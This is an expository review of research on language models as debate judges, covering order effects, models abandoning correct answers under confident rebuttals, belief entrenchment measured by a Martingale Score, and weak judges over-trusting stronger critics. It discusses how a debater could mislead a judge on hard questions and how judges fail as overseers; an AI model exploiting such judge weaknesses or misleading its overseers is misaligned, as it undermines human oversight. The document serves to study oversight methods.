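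The rule in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) more directly addresses whether the panel's answer is right. After each round, it finds earlier debates that looked similar at that stage and whose right answers are known. It uses how often those panels were right to calculate a cautious lower estimate of the chance that the present panel is right. It accepts the answer once this estimate is high enough, and can otherwise leave the question undecided. This limits how often it accepts a wrong answer, provided that debates that look similar are about equally reliable.

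That condition is hard to check in the debates Irving and colleagues had in mind, where an AI system knows things that the judge can't verify. The known answers would have to come from easier questions, and when a debater misleads the judge on a hard question, the debate may look just like an honest one on an easy question.

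## How language models update as judges

A language model judging a debate can process the whole transcript again each time the experimenter asks for a credence, so the first speech is as available to it at the end of the debate as at the start. A juror hears the opening speech once and afterwards has only her memory and her notes. Miller and Campbell explained order effects in their mock jurors by how fast people forget, but that explanation doesn't fit a model that processes the whole transcript each time.

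Order can still affect a model in two ways. The model may give more weight to text in some positions than in others, and it may treat a speech differently depending on whether the speech appears in a transcript or in a message addressed to the model.

Rereading should also help with rebuttals, because a model can go back and discount an argument that a speaker has undercut. But it may still fail to, and the models that Sanayei and colleagues tested followed the graph of attacks between arguments less well in longer debates.

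### Reading once, rereading or keeping notes

The simplest method is to give the model the finished transcript and ask for a verdict. Early models struggled with this because a full competitive debate could be longer than their input limit. Debatrix, a system from 2024, instead had the model analyse the speeches one at a time, reading its stored notes along with each new speech. In the paper's tests, its verdicts were closer to the actual results of debates than those of a model that judged the debate directly. Current models can take in much longer transcripts, so length is now a weaker reason for keeping notes.

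Notes also reintroduce part of the problem that human judges have. If the note on the second speech is only "strong evidence of pollution", the judge can't tell later that a broken analyser undercuts that evidence. The note also records how the argument looked before anyone had answered it.

Running a fresh copy of the model on the transcript after every turn avoids both problems but takes more computation. In a six-speech debate, the copies would read 21 speeches in total instead of six.

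Experimenters can use less compute by keeping one conversation going. The model gives a credence after turn two, and the experimenter sends it turn three as the next message. But the model then also reads its own earlier answer, and the new speech appears where a user's reply would normally be.

### Facing a challenge or comparing two answers

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how much this arrangement matters. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense. They then paired each model's answer and reasoning with those of another model that disagreed. They chose the pairs so that the original answer was right in about half of them and the rival answer was right in the rest.

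In one condition, the user sent the rival's reasoning as a follow-up message, and the model had to give a final answer. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and picked the one it judged more accurate. These are the averages over the eight models.

| | Follow-up rebuttal | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Model adopts the rival answer | 56.1% | 43.6% |
| … when its own answer was right | 45.2% | 31.1% |
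| … when its own answer was wrong | 66.4% | 55.7% |

Seven of the eight models were more persuaded by the same reasoning when it came as a rebuttal than when the two answers were presented side by side. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, which adopted the rival answer 86.0% of the time after a rebuttal and 56.5% side by side. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 36.2% and 26.5%. DeepSeek V3's gap of about five points was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini was the exception, adopting the rival answer 37.6% of the time after a rebuttal and 46.1% side by side.

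The effect on accuracy was much smaller. If exactly half the original answers were right and the models never switched to a third answer, they would end up right 60.6% of the time after a rebuttal and 62.3% of the time after a side-by-side comparison. The rebuttal made models give up right answers more often, but also wrong ones.

A confident tone could sway models more than an argument. They adopted a rival answer 84.5% of the time when the user wrote only "The answer should be C", but only 24.1% of the time when the user asked them to assess the bare answer without claiming it was correct. A model may treat the first message as a correction from someone who knows the answer, or even as an instruction. But the quality of the reasoning also mattered. In a sample of 319 rebuttals scored by another model, successful rebuttals were on average slightly better reasoned than the original answer,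 and unsuccessful ones were worse.

A judge reading a debate transcript is closer to the side-by-side condition, because the speeches come from two other parties and the judge hasn't yet taken a position. A judge that reports after every turn in one continuing conversation is closer to the rebuttal condition, so its credences might swing further towards each new speaker than if it had read the same speeches in a transcript. Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation. Experimenters who use a fresh copy of the judge at each turn already do something similar.

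### Position and the chance to reply

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that a model judge favoured the second speaker. Four models debated each other on 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. Each side had three turns. In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the 290 debates in each of the six pairings of models except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The human judges in Liu and colleagues' study favoured the first speaker instead.

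The result mixes the effect of position with the effect of having an extra reply. Over three sequential rounds, the second speaker can answer all three of the opponent's speeches, while the first speaker can answer only two. Carro and colleagues couldn't swap the speeches to separate these effects.

Simultaneous debates allow a cleaner test of position effects, because an experimenter can show the judge the two speeches of a round in either order, and any change in the verdict comes from position alone. The researchers judged their simultaneous debates in both orders, but they averaged the results to remove any position effect and didn't report its size. They could measure how much the last word helps by giving the first speaker of a sequential debate a closing reply and seeing how much of the second speaker's advantage remains.

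Another problem with the result is that the two speakers didn't have equally good sides. Before each sequential debate, the first speaker chose which side to argue, and the second had to take the other. The experimenters had told the first speaker that the judge was a character they had picked as likely to disagree with that model's own views. Models often switched to the side this character would like, but the actual judge had no such character and had instructions to be objective.

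Suppose two models debate whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have, and the first speaker is told that the judge admires people who bluff their way to success. The first speaker may then argue for lying, which leaves the second to argue for honesty. The researchers reran each debate with the other model speaking first, but if that model also chose to argue for lying, the second speaker argued for honesty both times.

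Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have been biased toward particular answers to these questions. Even in simultaneous debates, where each model argued both sides and the speeches appeared in both orders, it chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average. If its biases were usually close to the debaters' original views, the second speaker often had the side Haiku already favored. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the advantage came from speaking second.

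*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) has better evidence on the effect of presentation order, although it concerns web documents, not debates. Naphade asked models controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Naphade first recorded each model's answer without documents, then showed it one document supporting that answer and one opposing it, in both orders. The documents didn't refer to each other, so neither had the advantage of replying.

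All the models were more likely to keep their original answer when the supporting document came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the probability was 3.5% higher. This is a small primacy effect, the opposite of the result from the sequential debates. Both results could hold if models give slightly more weight to what comes first but can also be persuaded by an unanswered reply. The difference could also come from the choice of sides, or from the models, since the two experiments had no judge in common.

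Repetition had a larger effect than order. In another test, Naphade gave models up to ten documents that all opposed their original answer. The documents either came from different sources or paraphrased a single one.

| Model | Changed its answer, different sources | Changed its answer, one source paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
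| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

These models were double counting, since a paraphrase adds no new evidence. Different sources had more effect on Llama than paraphrases when there were only one or two documents, but paraphrases had more effect as the number of documents grew. Repetition mattered less when the model started with one document on each side. That is encouraging for debates, where there is always an opposing case, but some smaller models still gave paraphrases more weight than new sources.

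Asking a model what influenced it may not reveal these errors. Naphade asked Llama which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each one to check. Llama picked the right document on only 26% of questions. Guessing would have been right about 11% of the time, since questions had nine documents on average. A judge's written reasons are therefore a poor guide to which speech influenced it, and an experimenter will learn more by deleting a speech and running the judge again.

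### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the martingale property into a test for language models. They record a credence b before a step of reasoning and the change Δb after it, over many questions, and fit the straight line

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b.

The slope β₁, called the Martingale Score, should be zero for a rational judge. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that credences tend to drift back towards the middle, as they do for a judge who gives old evidence less and less weight.

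Suppose the slope is 0.10 and a judge at 0.5 stays there on average. A judge at 0.8 would then move to 0.83 on average after one step, because 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03, and to 0.94 after four steps. So a slope that looks small can make a judge nearly certain over a long debate.

The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions from prediction sites, opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and questions about whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned alone, step by step, or debated a copy of itself. The table gives the slopes per step when the models had no special instructions. An asterisk marks a slope significantly different from zero.

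| Model | Forecasts, alone | Forecasts, debate | Opinions, alone | Opinions, debate | Papers, alone | Papers, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.07* | 0.09 | 0.07* | 0.19* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.02* | 0.06 | 0.05* | 0.08 | 0.07* | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03* | −0.09 | 0.12* | 0.07 | 0.10* | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.08* | −0.02 | 0.12* | 0.10 | 0.10* | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.04* | 0.01 | 0.14* | 0.09 | 0.09* | 0.12 |
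| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02* | 0.01 | 0.10* | 0.11* | 0.08* | 0.17* |

The researchers also ran every test twice more, once telling the model to argue only for its existing belief and once telling it to be critical of that belief. The critical instruction made little difference overall. The three sets of instructions together gave 18 results for each kind of question. When models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. In debates, the slope was significant in none of the 18 results on forecasting, 4 on opinions and 11 on papers.

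He et al. conclude from a combined analysis that debate reduces entrenchment. The forecasts fit that conclusion, with an average slope over the 18 results of 0.04 for models reasoning alone and −0.01 in debate. The opinions fit it less clearly, with averages of 0.10 alone and 0.07 in debate. For papers, the average was higher in debate, at 0.14 compared with 0.06 alone. Few slopes were significant in debates, partly because they were estimated less precisely. DeepSeek V3's slope of −0.09 in forecasting debates was not significant, although slopes of 0.02 were significant for models reasoning alone.

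The models in the table are the speakers, so the results show less about differences between judges than the table suggests. GPT-4o supplied all the credences as an outside observer, reading the list of steps and giving a credence after each one. It saw the whole list at once but was told to use only the steps up to that point. If later steps influenced it anyway, its early credences would already lean towards the conclusion and then seem to strengthen, producing a positive slope without any entrenchment. GPT-4o's ratings had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each rated about 20 problems. The people did the task in the same way, so this agreement doesn't rule out the bias, but showing the observer one step at a time would.

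Random errors in the ratings can't explain the positive slopes, because a rating that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, which pushes the slope down. Excessive caution at the start is a better explanation. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to claims that are true 80% of the time, good arguments will on average move its rating further from 0.5, and the slope will be positive even though the judge is learning.

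The forecasts provide some evidence against the harmless explanation that the slope comes only from learning. If it did, a larger slope shouldn't go with worse forecasts. A judge who always says 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. In the forecasting tests without debate, models with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than that, and those with a score around 0.04 did worse. The researchers found no such relation for papers and suggest that acceptance decisions may be too noisy to serve as right answers.

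A slope of zero doesn't prove that a judge is rational, because she may still move predictably towards whoever speaks next. For debates, the regression should therefore also include the next speaker's side.

The slopes also differ in direction from what Augenblick and Rabin found in human forecasters. Excess movement like the forecasters' occurs when credences tend to drift back towards 0.5, whereas a positive Martingale Score means that credences tend to drift away from 0.5.

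### When models update on each other

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove another martingale result, for panels of models that revise their answers after reading each other's. Under their assumptions, a model's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round, so debate alone doesn't make the average model more accurate.

In this theory, each model has a count for every possible answer. A model with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 3/5, or 0.6, in the right answer, which is also its probability of giving that answer. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count each time it sees that answer. Suppose it sees five answers, its own and four from models with the same belief. On average three are right, so its expected counts become 6 and 4 and its expected belief stays at 0.6. In any one debate, chance may produce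 four or five right answers and raise its belief, or two or fewer and lower it.

This claim is stronger than the martingale property of a Bayesian judge. Here even someone who knows the right answer can't predict any improvement, because the models learn nothing from each other on average.

The proof depends on three assumptions.

- Each model chooses its answer at random according to its beliefs.
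- It counts the answers it sees and ignores the reasons for them, so a careful derivation counts the same as a guess.
- The models it listens to have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as it has itself.

The second assumption removes most of what a debate is supposed to contribute. If models could recognise a good argument, more of them would switch to right answers than to wrong ones, and the average belief in the right answer would rise. Choi and colleagues tested this with groups of five small models on seven sets of questions. The models' average individual accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the theory predicts.

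Groups of language models usually did no better by debating than by voting straight away. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single model was right 72.1% of the time on average, and a vote among five without discussion was right 76.9%. When each model saw all the others' answers, the group was right 73.8% of the time after two rounds and 70.5% after five. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting gave 72.4% and the best form of debate 69.9%. Debate was sometimes more accurate, as on questions about professional medicine, where giving the models roles such as doctor and psychologist raised its accuracy to 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote.

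Discussion can make a group's majority vote less accurate even if the average member's accuracy stays the same. If five independent models are each right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If discussion then leads all five to give the same answer, and their average accuracy is still 60%, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

The researchers propose ways to break the martingale by making right answers more likely to persist. In one, a model keeps its answer if it agreed with the majority in the previous round. In another, it adopts the majority's answer with probability 0.3. With Qwen2.5-7B, each rule raised average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the accuracy of voting without debate. Another version, in which any model that reached the right answer kept it, raised accuracy above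 80%, but it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

That last version shows that the groups lacked a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. An outside judge may have one. She listens to speakers who know more than she does, so the third assumption doesn't hold for her. She can also ask for a quotation or check a step of a proof, and give a speech more weight if it passes. And because she doesn't answer alongside the speakers, they don't copy her mistakes and repeat them back to her. The theorem therefore doesn't limit what she can learn from a debate, but a judge who only counts how many speakers agree would learn no more than the models in the theorem do.

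### Weak judges and strong critics

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether model judges do such checking. One model solved a problem, and a second copy of it, acting as critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic. The problems came from programming contests, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and difficult mathematics. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has a very similar design and findings, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence.

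Many of the solutions were correct, so a judge could score well on accuracy by approving all of them. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, that judge is 60.8% accurate. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that approves everything gets only 0.38 out of a possible 1.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution alone | Solution with its author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
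|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
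| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after the author's defence in five of the eight pairings. The gains were about 11 percentage points for both pairs on logic and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code. On mathematics, they were 5.0 for gpt-oss and 2.5 for the larger Qwen pair. The gains came mostly from judges rejecting more wrong solutions, where the critic could point to an inconsistency in a puzzle's grid or a test case that broke the program.

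The gain for gpt-oss in mathematics came instead from avoiding the harm done by a one-sided defence. Its judge scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution, and 0.68 when it also heard the solution's author defend it. A full debate brought the score back to 0.75, no better than the judge's own reading. Debate clearly improved on the solution alone in only four of the eight pairings.

The later rebuttals consistently added little. This fits the idea that the judge needs only one specific objection to check, although both sides wrote their rebuttals at the same time and may have had little new to say. The judge read the critic after the author in every round, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the critic's arguments from the effect of coming second.

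Elasky and colleagues read transcripts to find out why some judges failed to benefit. The weak judges often summarised the critic's reasoning without testing it, and when they tried to check it, they made basic arithmetic mistakes. Other judges were already as good as the critic at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so they had little to gain.

Even the judges that benefited may have relied heavily on the critic's authority. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss, the figures were 0.90 and 0.56. Some of the drop is expected, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. But the researchers suspect that much of the benefit came from judges accepting a better critic's verdict, despite instructions to check the solution themselves.

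Trusting whoever sounds more expert would be a serious weakness in a judge if the critic had a reason to mislead. In this study, the critic could agree with the author whenever it thought the solution was right, and one commenter objected that the setup was closer to assisted grading than to debate. In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, one side has to argue against the right answer, and such a judge would have no protection against that side's arguments.

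A simple test would be to give the judge a correct solution and a confident but false criticism of it, then measure how often the judge changes its verdict. The researchers could also use a critic from a different model family, because their critics and judges may have had the same blind spots. In that case, even a judge that checked carefully would miss the critic's mistakes.
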